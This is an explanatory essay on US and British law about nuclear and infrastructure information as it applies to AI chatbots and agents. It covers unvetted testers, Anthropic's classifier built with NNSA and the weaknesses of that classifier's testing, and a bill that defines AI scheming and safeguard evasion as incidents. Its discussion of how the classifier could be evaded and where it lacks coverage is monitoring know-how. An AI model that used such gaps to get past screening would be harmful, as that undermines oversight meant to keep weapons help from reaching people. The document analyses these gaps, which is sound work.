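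But The Progressive's editors had read the article and chosen to print it. Usually nobody at an AI company reads an answer before the user does, and the answer may not have existed until the user asked for it. In *Governing AI R&D*, a legal analysis of possible AI regulation, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the First Amendment's protection of speech probably covers a model's text as the work of the human who used the tool, not as the model's own speech. A company could argue that if the user is the speaker under the First Amendment, the user is also the one who communicates, which would help the company at the user's expense.

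The state-of-mind requirement is a harder obstacle. In Zhang and Henderson's reading, Warren assumed the magazine had "reason to believe" once he found the article harmful. They suggest that a court could treat AI developers the same way, especially those who have publicly warned that their models might pose nuclear risks. Warren's own findings weaken this reading. He found that officials had told the editors, by telephone and then in person, that this particular article contained Restricted Data and that publishing it would help other nations. A developer who has warned in general terms about future models has received no such notice about a particular answer. The statute also requires reason to believe that the data *will* be used to do harm, not just that it could be.

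This changes once a tester tells a company that its model produces what looks like a weapon design. If the company then leaves the model as it was, it is in much the same position as the editors were after the telephone call.

#### Whether weights can be secret

The offence covers any document, plan or other information "involving or incorporating" Restricted Data, which is broad enough to include a file of numbers. If a model had memorised a leaked design and could reproduce it, the model's weights could plausibly count as a copy.

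The idea that a model's weights can be born secret fits badly when the model works out nuclear information by reasoning. In the Progressive ruling, Warren mentioned the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in Life magazine. Taylor's result may have been sensitive, but it would be odd to say that he had Restricted Data in his head before he did the calculation. A model that can reason its way to a design from ordinary physics is more like Taylor than like a stolen document. Zhang and Henderson ask the government to evaluate both models that may contain nuclear information and systems that could reconstruct it through research. As models get better at science, reconstruction will probably become a bigger problem than stored information.

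They also conclude that the Act may override state laws on nuclear risks from AI because it lacks a savings clause, a provision that preserves other laws. But the section of the U.S. Code just before the injunction power provides that the information offences do not exclude "the applicable provisions of any other laws". Whether those words cover state law is open to argument, but a state would certainly rely on them.

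#### Whether wrong or incomplete answers count

The definition covers "all data concerning" weapon design and doesn't require the data to be correct, so on its face it includes a design that would never work. The department's rules in the eCFR are narrower, requiring that unauthorised release could reasonably be expected to cause undue risk. The official who decides must consider, among other things, whether the information would significantly help an adversary and whether it is already so widely known that classifying it would make the classification system look foolish. If there is significant doubt, the official can't classify the information. Under these rules, an answer that is entirely nonsense should not qualify for classification.

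Incomplete answers are more dangerous. Warren blocked the Progressive article because he expected it to save a government time, even though it wouldn't supply everything that government needed. Accuracy also mattered, since he found the article more accurate and detailed than anything yet in print. A long answer from a chatbot will often mix correct statements with errors, and only somebody who knows the secret can tell which is which.

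An expert's corrections to a flawed answer can also be sensitive, as a case from 1940 suggests. According to Quist, American scientists voluntarily withheld a measurement showing that a common material would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to a scarcer material. If the Americans had published their result, the Germans might have found their mistake.

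#### Whether the doctrine is constitutional

A prior restraint is an order that forbids publication in advance, and US courts presume it to be unconstitutional. Warren justified his order against The Progressive by comparing the article to news of troop movements in wartime, which the Supreme Court had recognised in 1931 as a narrow exception. He also considered the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. He reasoned that the case was different because the history covered past events and no statute specifically forbade its publication.

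His reasoning fits a detailed, accurate design better than it fits anything a tester is likely to want to publish. Mark and Scher find that classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint, which the government could defend only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They think the First Amendment protects academic research but probably not model weights. If they are right, a court would be more willing to block the release of a model than of a paper about it. A court might well uphold an order to remove one technical passage but strike down an order against the whole study. In the Progressive case, the government asked the court to block only the technical passages.

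Prosecuting a researcher after publication raises a different constitutional question from blocking publication with an injunction. The *Progressive* ruling concerned only an injunction, so a researcher can't infer from it how a criminal trial would go.

The claim that a chatbot's answer can be Restricted Data is sound, because the definition does not depend on who or what wrote the text. The claim that the developer commits a crime when the model gives such an answer is much weaker, at least until someone tells the developer about the answer. The claim about weights is plausible for models that have memorised a secret but doubtful for models that can derive one.

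### The tester without a clearance

Suppose an independent researcher with no security clearance is testing whether a chatbot refuses questions about nuclear weapons. On one attempt, it gives a long technical answer that the researcher can't evaluate.

Generating the answer was probably not a crime. As Quist points out, the Act does not forbid generating Restricted Data, and acquiring it is an offence only for someone who intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. It is less clear whether keeping the answer is legal. Quist notes that someone without a clearance could create Restricted Data and then not be allowed to possess it. A researcher who stores one copy while finding out what to do is unlikely to be prosecuted, but the government could demand the copy and perhaps go to court for it.

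Copies of a transcript are a bigger risk than the original. Many research teams automatically save transcripts to a shared drive, and many send them to a second AI model for grading. Each step passes the text to other people or another company before anyone has decided whether it is sensitive. A team that plans to ask a model nuclear questions should switch off such steps beforehand.

The researcher can report the answer to the developer without repeating it, because the developer normally has its own record of the conversation and its staff can find it from a time and an account name. Showing the text to a university colleague for a second opinion is harder to justify, because the colleague may pass it on. If the colleague is trustworthy, the researcher has no reason to expect harm and so probably commits no offence. But if the researcher's employer is a federal contractor, the offence depends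 on whether there was reason to believe that the text was Restricted Data, regardless of whether the researcher expected harm.

The researcher has almost no way of knowing whether the answer was Restricted Data. Officials restrict access to the guides that define what is classified. According to the eCFR, people with access to Restricted Data must not confirm whether information in the open literature is classified or even technically accurate, because their comments could do more damage than the original text. The physicists best able to judge the answer therefore must not comment on it if it gets out. An expert without that access who calls the answer plausible is making an informed guess.

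Anyone may write to the department's Office of Classification with a question about its policies. Under the rules in the eCFR, the director tries to reply within 60 days, and nobody may suffer retribution for asking. This procedure is for policy questions, not for reviewing transcripts, so a first letter should ask how to submit the material without including it. The Progressive's experience suggests that asking can be both useful and risky. The magazine got an answer in two days, but that answer gave the government its evidence that the editors knew what they had. If officials ask an author to delete certain sentences, even that request reveals which sentences were right.

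The researcher can still publish that a named model failed to refuse a nuclear weapons question and gave a long technical answer, which the researcher has withheld and did not evaluate. That statement contains no design information, but it is a weak finding because readers can't tell whether the model revealed a secret or made something up. Someone with a security clearance has to check, as US government staff have done in testing Anthropic's Claude.

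### The British offence

Britain has an offence closer to the ordinary work of infrastructure researchers. Section 79 of the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 makes it a crime to disclose information that might prejudice the security of a nuclear site or of nuclear material, if the person intends that result or is reckless about it. The maximum sentence is seven years.

The section 79 offence depends on the effect that disclosure might have, not on whether the information belongs to a secret category or an official has classified it. An AI-written plan for getting past the defences of a British power station could qualify even if every fact in it came from public documents, whereas the same plan for an American station would probably not be Restricted Data. Section 79 might not cover a general explanation of weapon physics, the American law's main concern, unless it bore on the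 security of a site or its material.

The British threshold is also lower in two respects. The offence covers disclosures that "might" prejudice security, and it requires only recklessness (roughly, consciously taking an unreasonable risk) rather than reason to believe that harm will follow. A team that asked the site's operator to review a draft, and removed the details the operator objected to, would be hard to call reckless. Publishing a working plan because it made the paper more convincing would leave the team with a much weaker defence. The offence also applies to British nationals and companies abroad, so a British tester at an American AI company may have to comply with both laws.

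## Testing AI on nuclear weapons knowledge when the results are classified

Anthropic leaves it to people with security clearances to test its models for nuclear weapons knowledge. Its partner is the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the US nuclear stockpile. NNSA's experts are not allowed to tell the company most of what they know, so the two had to build a safeguard without sharing all their information with each other.

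### How the two sides built a classifier

Testing began in April 2024 with Claude 3 Sonnet and later moved to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). NNSA staff tested whether people could misuse the models to develop weapons. They did this in a top secret environment, where Anthropic believed no frontier model had been used before. The company did not disclose the results.

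According to Anthropic, the partners moved from measuring the risk to monitoring for it after a year of red-teaming. NNSA gave the company a list of risk indicators, signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic's staff. They used it to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into concerning and benign.

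Anthropic could not test the classifier by asking NNSA to mark its results on real conversations, because the company had to protect its users' data. NNSA could not share the classified knowledge its experts would use to judge an answer. Anthropic therefore generated synthetic prompts from NNSA's examples, some concerning and some benign, each with an expected label. The company made more than 300, a spokesperson said in FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked that the scores matched the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the cycle.

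| Material | NNSA | Anthropic | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed red-teaming results | Yes | Summary only | No |
| Classified knowledge behind the indicators | Yes | No | No |
| Risk indicators | Yes | Yes | No |
| Synthetic prompts and their labels | Yes | Yes | Approximate number only |
| Real user conversations | No | Yes | No |
| Test scores | Yes | Yes | Three percentages |

The labels probably made this possible. An NNSA expert can mark a prompt as concerning just by recognising what the user is after, without revealing whether any answer would be correct. Officials who are not allowed to confirm the accuracy of a published bomb design can still say that a request for one is worrying.

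Anthropic said the hardest part of the project was bridging the gap between a security agency and a private company, which was harder than the technical work. It promised to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. The public got a description of the process, but not the indicators or the prompts. There is a good case for withholding both, because a list of the signs NNSA looks for would help someone disguise a request and might also reveal which parts of weapons work the government considers most sensitive.

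### What an outsider can infer from three percentages

When Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, it reported that in preliminary tests the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the benign ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. The classifier missed the other 5.2% of harmful prompts, but Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) first described these as harmless conversations that the classifier had flagged, then corrected the story.

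The company did not state how many of the prompts were harmful. An outsider can estimate the number, though, and the estimates that follow are inferences from the published figures, not results that Anthropic or NNSA reported. Since the classifier made no mistakes on benign prompts, every error was a missed harmful prompt. If *p* is the harmful share of the test, then:

0.052 × *p* = 0.038, so *p* ≈ 0.73

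About 73% of the 300 test prompts were harmful, though rounding in the published figures allows anything from about 71% to 75%. That makes about 219 harmful prompts, of which the classifier missed 11 or 12, and only about 81 benign ones.

Zero errors in 81 benign conversations is weaker evidence than "zero false positives" suggests. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of benign conversations would still make no errors on 81 of them 44% of the time. Even at a rate of 3.6%, it would make none one time in 20. By the usual 95% standard, the test rules out only false-positive rates above roughly 4%.

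The false-positive rate matters because most people who ask about nuclear subjects are harmless. Suppose 100,000 conversations touch on nuclear matters and 10 of them are real attempts to get help with a weapon. The classifier would catch nine or ten. It would also flag about 3,600 innocent conversations at a false-positive rate of 3.6%, or about 100 at 0.1%. Reviewers could read 100 conversations carefully, but probably not 3,600. Anthropic would have needed to test about 3,000 benign prompts without an error to show that the rate was below 0.1%.

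The detection rate is also uncertain, with a plausible range of about 91% to 97% for a test of this size. Both ranges assume that the prompts were independent of each other and new to the classifier, but neither assumption is certain. Anthropic generated the prompts from NNSA's examples, so many may have been alike. It also refined the classifier between rounds and did not say whether the final figures came from new prompts. Axios reported that the company used synthetic prompts for both training and testing.

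Overall accuracy, which Anthropic and the news coverage put first, is the least useful of the three figures because it depends on the mix of prompts. A filter that flagged every prompt would have scored 73% on this test, and one that flagged none would be right nearly all the time in real traffic, where few prompts need flagging.

#### False alarms in real conversations

By the time of the announcement, Anthropic was already running the classifier on part of Claude's traffic, where it soon made a kind of mistake that had not appeared in the test. During a period of conflict in the Middle East, it flagged some conversations in which people asked Claude about nuclear weapons in the news. A second tool, which reviews groups of flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as discussions of current events. Anthropic concluded that real conversations fall into grey areas that synthetic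 prompts seldom capture, and that several tools work better together than one alone.

The company also reported that the classifier flagged deliberately worrying prompts from some of its own red-teamers, who were running routine tests and didn't know about the classifier. This is better evidence than another synthetic test, since nobody wrote those prompts with the classifier in mind. But this also means nobody was trying to evade it, as a careful attacker would.

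Anthropic didn't publish the number of false alarms or correct detections in real traffic, or the share of traffic the classifier watched. Without that share, the 94.8% detection rate is a limited measure of protection. If the classifier watched 10% of conversations, it would catch fewer than 10% of harmful ones. The company had some reason to withhold the share, since a low figure might encourage an attacker to take the chance. It's harder to see how publishing the number of benign test prompts would help anyone build a bomb or get past the filter.

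### What system cards now report

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing how they tested it and what risks they found. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 is about 150 pages long. It has around a dozen pages on biological tests, with scores and thresholds, and one paragraph on radiological and nuclear risks. In that paragraph Anthropic says that it runs no nuclear tests of its own and does not publish the results of NNSA's. It adds that NNSA gives the company only "high-level metrics and guidance". (It also dates the formal partnership from February 2024, two months before the testing that Axios described.)

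The developer itself doesn't have the full results. When Anthropic decides whether a model is safe to release, it can weigh the biological evidence in detail, but on nuclear weapons it has to rely largely on NNSA's summary. This goes further than ordinary redaction, where the publisher knows what was removed.

In *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, which discusses the same card, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Google and Anthropic both describe tests that taught them a lot but don't give the results. He added, "I get it, but damn it." He was complaining about the cards in general, but the law gives the companies a better excuse for withholding the results of nuclear tests than other results.

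Later cards contain less about nuclear weapons. In its summary, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, lists evaluations of chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and misalignment, but not nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, has no nuclear section in its table of contents. In 2025 Anthropic measured its models against thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, but by September 2026 the corresponding thresholds had new names, CB-1 and CB-2, and covered only chemical and biological weapons.

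A missing section does not show that the testing stopped, since the company never published the results anyway, but it does mean that readers of the system card can no longer tell whether someone with a clearance examined the model. There is also a political reason to wonder whether the testing continued. *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (PBS NewsHour, 2026) reports that the Trump administration gave that order on 27 February 2026, after a dispute over the limits Anthropic sets on military use. Agencies had six months to phase the technology out. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem (*Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026) that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology. The order could easily have left cautious officials to decide whether testing a model for weapons risks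 counts as "using" it.

### Would a model without secrets need a classifier?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, has a background in nuclear safety. AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan* says she regards Anthropic's promise as both a magic trick and security theatre. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data. If Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, it has none to reveal, and a classifier that blocks it from revealing them protects nothing. By the same reasoning, a test in which the model reveals no secrets proves very little.

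Khlaaf's premise may be true, but Anthropic is badly placed to confirm it. The company trained Claude Opus 4.5 on public web pages, non-public data from third parties and conversations from users who had agreed to this use, among other sources. Classified information sometimes leaks onto public websites, and staff without clearances wouldn't recognise it in the training data. NNSA's testers might recognise it in the model's answers, which is a reason to run the tests even if Khlaaf is right.

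The argument also does not cover secrets that a model could derive, as the Princeton student John Aristotle Phillips tried to do from public sources. Zhang and Henderson want the government to test for this ability, which has probably grown since Anthropic announced the classifier. Anthropic describes its September 2026 model as improved in "novel mathematical and scientific reasoning".

The best reply is that the classifier looks for people who seem to be trying to develop a weapon, and such a person is worth noticing even if Claude gives a useless answer. A bank would similarly want to know about a customer who asks how to open the vault, even if the clerk doesn't know how. On this view, the classifier could be worth having even if NNSA's red-team tests had all found nothing.

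Part of Khlaaf's criticism still holds. Announcing a nuclear safeguard suggests to the public that the model is powerful enough to be dangerous and that its maker has the danger under control. Outsiders can't check either claim while the results are withheld. If the shortage of bomb material is the main barrier, as Phillips believed, even a perfect filter on knowledge adds only a little protection.

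### Can outsiders judge a risk model they cannot see?

Oliver Stephenson, of the Federation of American Scientists, objects that Anthropic has not published the risk model behind its work. A risk model sets out who might misuse the AI, what they currently lack and how much the AI would add. Without it, a reader can't tell whether the classifier is meant to stop a curious student or a government with a weapons programme, and so can't judge whether 94.8% is good enough. The federation's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) has since made the broader argument that nobody should accept high-stakes AI outputs wholly on trust in an institution instead of on verifiable evidence.

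Anthropic could reply that a full risk model would name the steps that a would-be bomb-maker finds hardest, which are close to the core of what the government classifies. That is a fair reason to withhold the technical part, but the company could still say which kinds of attacker it has in mind and what it compares the model with, and in 2025 it partly did. The Opus 4.5 card describes two thresholds that cover nuclear weapons along with other kinds. A model reaches the lower one if it significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons, and the higher one if it substantially helps moderately resourced state programmes. Anthropic measured the help against the tools available in 2023. These definitions contained nothing an attacker could use.

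In the same card, Anthropic admits that it has a limited understanding of the actors the higher threshold concerns and the capabilities that matter to them, partly because of "information access restrictions". It was writing mainly about biological weapons, and the problem is presumably worse for nuclear weapons, on which it gets only summaries. If so, Stephenson is asking the company for something it may not fully have. NNSA would have to write the public version, much as it wrote a version of its indicators that Anthropic could read. Because the thresholds no longer mention nuclear weapons, his criticism is stronger now than it was in 2025.

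### The ATOMIC Act

NNSA's tests of Claude were voluntary, and a quarrel between a company and a president put them in doubt. U.S. Congress' *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), or ATOMIC Act, would give such testing a basis in law by directing NNSA to set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI for nuclear risks. The bill was introduced in the House as H.R. 9965 on 27 July, and its sponsors are Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, and Sara Jacobs, a Democrat from California.

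The ATOMIC Act would have the Energy Department's national laboratories test AI models, according to a statement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026). The laboratories would look for models that generate sensitive nuclear information, get around their own safeguards, deceive people or behave unpredictably when the stakes are high. The bill would require developers to give the laboratories secure access and technical information, and would protect the developers' trade secrets. The programme would last seven years, with a first report to Congress within one year and annual updates after that.

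The bill defines an "AI nuclear incident" in five parts, as summarised by Deseret News (2026):

- an AI system generates technical information, instructions or assistance likely to help someone unlawfully develop, acquire or use a nuclear weapon or nuclear material
- it generates Restricted Data
- someone loses control of nuclear weapons, material or facilities
- a foreign adversary or terrorist organisation gains unauthorised access to such a system, manipulates it or interferes with it
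- an AI system shows scheming behaviour that relates to weapons, materials, facilities or stockpiles

The first part does not require the information to be secret, so a plan assembled entirely from public facts, like those GAO's investigators got from chatbots, could count if it concerned a nuclear weapon. This partly answers Khlaaf's objection, because a model with no secrets in its training data could still cause an incident. The second part assumes that software can generate Restricted Data. Zhang and Henderson defend this reading of the Atomic Energy Act, but a bill that Congress has not passed gives it no legal support. Read literally, the second part would also count a successful red-team test as an incident, so the programme would need a way to distinguish its own tests from the events it is meant to prevent.

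It is less clear which companies the bill covers. Jacobs's office says it applies only to developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years. Deseret News reports that developers using very large amounts of computing power would also qualify, and names OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta as likely candidates. Andrew Caprio, an aide to Maloy, told the newspaper that testing the largest developers would in effect test the smaller ones too, since many of them train their models on the larger companies' output. This argument is only partly convincing, because a small developer can copy a large model's abilities that way without copying its safeguards. The classifier on Claude's traffic, for example, doesn't screen what somebody does with a different model at home.

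The reports to Congress matter most for publication. They would describe the trends, capabilities and risks that the laboratories had observed across several companies, which no developer can do from its own tests. Jacobs does not promise in the statement that the public would see them. A version without technical details could still settle questions that outsiders cannot currently judge, such as whether newer models give more help with nuclear weapons than older ones.

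The bill went to the House Science, Space and Technology Committee, as ExchangeMonitor's *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee* (2026) reported on 30 July. If it does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

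## Protected information about plants, grids and chemical sites

Infrastructure studies seldom involve Restricted Data, but other US laws restrict much of what they might contain, such as a plant's guard arrangements or a grid operator's assessment of its own weak points. This kind of facility information is called protected unclassified information. Officials have not classified it, but only approved people may legally share it.

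Congress created the categories of protected information one at a time, for different agencies, and they fit together badly. Researchers most need to know whom each category binds. Most bind only people who received the information from the government or a facility's owner, and don't apply to someone who works out the same thing from public sources.

| Category | What it covers | Who may see it | Who is bound | Penalty |
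|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards Information | Detailed security measures at commercial nuclear sites | People with a need to know who pass a background check | Anyone who produces, receives or acquires it | Civil fines; up to two years in prison if wilful |
| Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information (UCNI) | Design and security of government nuclear defence sites; some formerly secret weapon details | People with an official need; others on written request | People who have, had or seek access | Up to $337,966 per violation; possible prosecution |
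| Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII) | Engineering and vulnerability details in federal hands | Agencies, owners, and approved applicants | The regulator's staff, and people who sign an agreement | For staff, dismissal or possible prosecution |
| Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI) | Security assessments, plans and inspection records | People with a need to know | Anyone who has it and should recognise it | Civil fines, but no enforcement since July 2023 |
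| Worst-case chemical accident analyses | How far a release could spread | Anyone, on paper and in small numbers | Officials, contractors and approved researchers | Fines, but no prison |
| Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) | Security information that companies volunteer to the government | Government staff and contractors with a need to know | Mainly government staff and contractors | For federal staff, dismissal and up to a year in prison |

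### Nuclear sites

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses commercial reactors, controls Safeguards Information. The category covers detailed security measures at reactors, enrichment plants, fuel factories and spent-fuel stores, and for some nuclear shipments. The commission explained in the Federal Register (2005) that the material is unclassified but holders handle it more like classified information than like other sensitive records. To see it, a person needs a work-related reason and must pass a background check that includes fingerprinting.

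eCFR's *Protection of Safeguards Information* requires any person who "produces, receives, or acquires" Safeguards Information to protect it, not only licensed companies. Because the rule covers anyone who "produces" the information, this category has a wider reach than the others and could matter to a researcher who has never been near a plant.

UCNI is the Department of Energy's category for information about the government's own nuclear defence sites, so it does not cover ordinary commercial power stations. Officials can apply the label only if the information meets all five conditions in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information*. It must be government information, concern defence programmes, and deal with facility design, security measures or formerly secret weapon details. Its release must be likely enough to significantly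 help a thief, a saboteur or an illegal bomb-maker, and it must not be exempt, as basic science is. Facts that a private researcher discovers independently normally fail the first condition.

Officials may not use the Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information (UCNI) label to hide a mistake or prevent embarrassment. They also may not apply it to a document that anyone can find in a library or with an ordinary internet search, although they may still protect the same facts in a non-public document. Penalties apply to negligent violations as well as intentional ones. A government contractor who pasted UCNI into an outside company's chatbot would probably have transferred it to an unauthorised party, even if nobody at the company ever read it.

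### The power grid

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission between states, holds engineering studies that an attacker would find useful. *Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII)* (2020), in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets FERC or the Secretary of Energy protect information about critical electric infrastructure that a federal agency has generated or received. This includes specific engineering, vulnerability or design details that could help someone plan an attack, if they are exempt from public records requests and do more than give a general location. For example, an analysis of what would fail without a particular installation might qualify.

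A researcher outside government can apply to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to see Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII). The researcher must explain why the work depends on the information and whether anything else would suffice, and a FERC official weighs that need against the information's sensitivity. A successful applicant must sign a non-disclosure agreement, use the material only for the stated purpose and discuss it only with other authorised people. FERC may audit compliance and demand the material back.

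A designation lasts up to five years, and officials can renew it. Even if it lapses, recipients must keep protecting the material until FERC formally decides that it no longer qualifies. A team therefore can't count on being able to publish the details after five years.

The sanctions in FERC's regulation apply only to its commissioners, staff and agents. FERC could presumably refuse further access to an outsider who broke a nondisclosure agreement, or take them to court, but the agreement doesn't bind a researcher who never signed it.

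### Chemical sites

In 2007 the Department of Homeland Security began requiring high-risk chemical facilities to assess their vulnerabilities and write security plans. Those documents and the government's inspection records are classed as chemical-terrorism vulnerability information (CVI). *Chemical-terrorism vulnerability information* (2024), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires people with a need to know to protect CVI, as must anyone else who gains access to material that they know, or reasonably should know, to be CVI. This duty binds a journalist who receives a leaked security plan, but not a neighbour who can see the fence from the road. The department can fine violators and order them to retrieve what they released.

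Congress let the legal authority for this programme expire in July 2023. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran it, says in *Defining Chemical-Terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI)* that it cannot enforce the regulations. Congress does not appear to have revived the programme. GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, describes it as discontinued and reports that CISA's chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 between fiscal years 2024 and 2025.

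The current eCFR still defines Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI), so the rules remain in place, but there is no one to enforce them. A researcher who holds an old site assessment would be unwise to treat the lack of enforcement as permission to publish. A weakness that an inspector recorded in 2022 may still exist, and a contract may separately require the researcher to keep it secret.

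#### Worst-case accidents

Chemical plants have to estimate how far a toxic or flammable release could spread in the worst case, and in the late 1990s the US government was preparing to put these analyses online. Congress halted this with the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999), which required the president to weigh the increased risk of terrorism from publication and the incentive that publicity gives companies to make their plants safer.

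The resulting rules, in eCFR's *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information* (2000), make single analyses easy to read and large numbers hard to collect. Anyone with photo identification can visit one of at least 50 reading rooms and read paper copies for up to 10 facilities a month, located anywhere in the country. At that rate, one person would need more than eight years to read the analyses for 1,000 facilities. Readers can't remove the copies or mechanically reproduce them. People can also read the analyses for facilities that could affect the area where they live or work, and an online tool shows whether an address might be within reach of a release.

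The 1999 law bars officials, contractors and "qualified researchers" from publishing the analyses in their original form or any statewide or national ranking of named facilities based on them. Such a ranking could consist entirely of facts found in the separate documents, so Congress evidently thought that assembling those facts created a danger of its own. GAO later found the same danger in the chatbots' attack plans.

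Offenders can face fines of up to $1 million a year in total, but not prison. The law applies only to the listed groups. It also lets officials share the same results in another format, so a fire chief can tell a public meeting how far a cloud might travel. This exception makes sense if the law is meant mainly to stop bulk collection rather than to keep the results secret.

Approved researchers can get the analyses for named facilities without visiting reading rooms. By accepting this better data, they take on a duty not to disseminate it, which the general public does not have.

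### Information that companies volunteer

Congress created Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) in 2002, and it covers every sector. A company that voluntarily tells the Department of Homeland Security about a weakness can ask for protection. If the department agrees, the government can't release the submission under public records laws, and regulators generally can't use it against the company. A federal employee who knowingly discloses it without permission can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year.

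A company that submits information about its own weakness as Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) is still free to discuss that weakness, and the law preserves everyone's right to obtain the same facts in other lawful ways. A company therefore can't silence a critic by submitting the critic's findings as PCII.

### Receiving information and deriving it

Suppose a researcher gives an AI agent public maps of a regional grid and asks it to rank the equipment by how much damage its loss would cause. The agent lists 20 installations. The researcher has never worked for a utility, held a government contract or signed a non-disclosure agreement.

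The list is the sort of vulnerability information that FERC protects, but it isn't CEII, because no federal agency generated or received it. It isn't PCII either, since nobody submitted it to the government. The protected categories therefore probably leave the researcher free to publish all of it, though publishing it to help an attacker could be a crime under other laws.

Publishing the list could still be a bad idea, as an invented example shows. Suppose the region has 1,000 installations, of which 20 are critical, and the agent lists 20 installations, 12 of which are critical. An attacker who chose at random from all 1,000 would pick a critical installation 2% of the time. An attacker who chose at random from the list would pick one 60% of the time, 30 times as often. If the researcher asked the grid operator to mark the correct answers and published those too, the figure would be 100%.

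The researcher could instead report that 12 of the agent's 20 choices were right, without naming any. Utilities and AI developers would learn what the agent can do, but the result would not help anyone choose a target. An attacker would also learn that the approach works, so the agent's instructions and code need the same care as the list. Other researchers could check the method on a synthetic grid model, an artificial network that behaves like a real one.

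#### When a deriver becomes a recipient

The legal position is less clear if the researcher warns the government. Once the list reaches FERC, it is information "provided to the Commission", so officials could designate it as CEII. The Code of Federal Regulations prohibits unauthorised disclosure of CEII but does not specify whether this applies to someone who created the information independently. It provides no sanction for such a person, and a court would probably hesitate to let an agency silence researchers about their own work just because they had reported it, though the wording leaves some room for argument.

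Not asking for protection is also risky, because FERC treats unmarked information as CEII only if officials designate it. A careful researcher would mark the list as CEII, justify the marking and attach a redacted public version where feasible, as FERC requires. The researcher would also keep dated copies of the maps and the agent's output to show that the work came first and used only public sources.

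Researchers may want to check the list against official data, but after signing FERC's agreement and reading the real vulnerability studies, they could no longer easily show that a later ranking came only from maps. One solution is to finish and archive the public-source work before applying for access. A larger team could also keep some members away from protected material and let the others tell them only what FERC has approved.

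Nuclear sites are the most likely exception to the distinction. A researcher whose agent reconstructed a reactor's security arrangements from public sources might, in the ordinary sense of the word, "produce" Safeguards Information. The rule could also be read more narrowly, as covering people such as consultants who write a plant's security plan. The underlying statute protects information that identifies a licence holder's detailed security measures, which a guess may not do. An accurate guess would, however, and as with Restricted Data, the researcher can't tell whether a guess is accurate. Anyone with results about a named reactor should therefore contact the regulator or the operator before showing them to others.

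Analysis of public sources alarmed officials long before AI agents existed. In 2003 the Washington Post reported on Sean Gorman, a doctoral student at George Mason University who had used public material to map American industries and the fibre-optic cables connecting them. Richard Clarke, a former White House cybersecurity adviser, told the newspaper that once Gorman had his grade, he and his professor should burn the dissertation. Because Gorman had derived his results from public material, the protected categories gave officials little to use against him, but the university restricted the sensitive results anyway. Persuasion worked because it involved one student with a supervisor. It would work less well on thousands of people who could each ask an agent for a similar map.

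### Two studies that officials delayed

Recipients have the opposite problem, because the government may control the release of their work even when they believe it contains nothing sensitive. This happened twice to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Both cases involved classification, either in addition to the categories above or instead of them.

The longer delay involved *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System*, a report by the National Research Council, the Academies' research arm. The Department of Homeland Security paid for the study. The council's committee finished the report in 2007 and believed it contained no restricted information, but the department classified all of it. The council asked for the guidance behind the decision but did not get it. It formally requested a new review in 2010, and in 2012 the department declassified all but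 several pages. The report came out that November.

The committee had recommended ways to make the grid easier to restore after an attack, including stocks of spares for equipment that takes a long time to replace. The department had the report throughout and could act on it. State regulators, legislators and most utilities, who would have been responsible for much of the spending and planning, could not read the committee's reasoning. The measures would also have helped after storms, but the report was not published until about two weeks after Hurricane Sandy cut power to millions of people.

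It is harder to tell what the delay protected. By 2012 officials thought that only a few pages still needed secrecy. The rest had probably never been dangerous, since grid equipment lasts for decades and its weaknesses were unlikely to disappear in five years. Officials may have feared in 2007 that the report brought too many separate weaknesses together; the 1999 chemical law treated rankings as dangerous for the same reason. But that concern would have supported editing the report, not withholding all of it.

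The earlier dispute directly involved Safeguards Information. Congress had asked the Academies whether terrorists could release radiation from the used fuel stored at nuclear power stations, and wanted a classified report and an unclassified summary. The committee delivered the classified report in July 2004. The Academies and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission then argued for months over which details the public version could contain.

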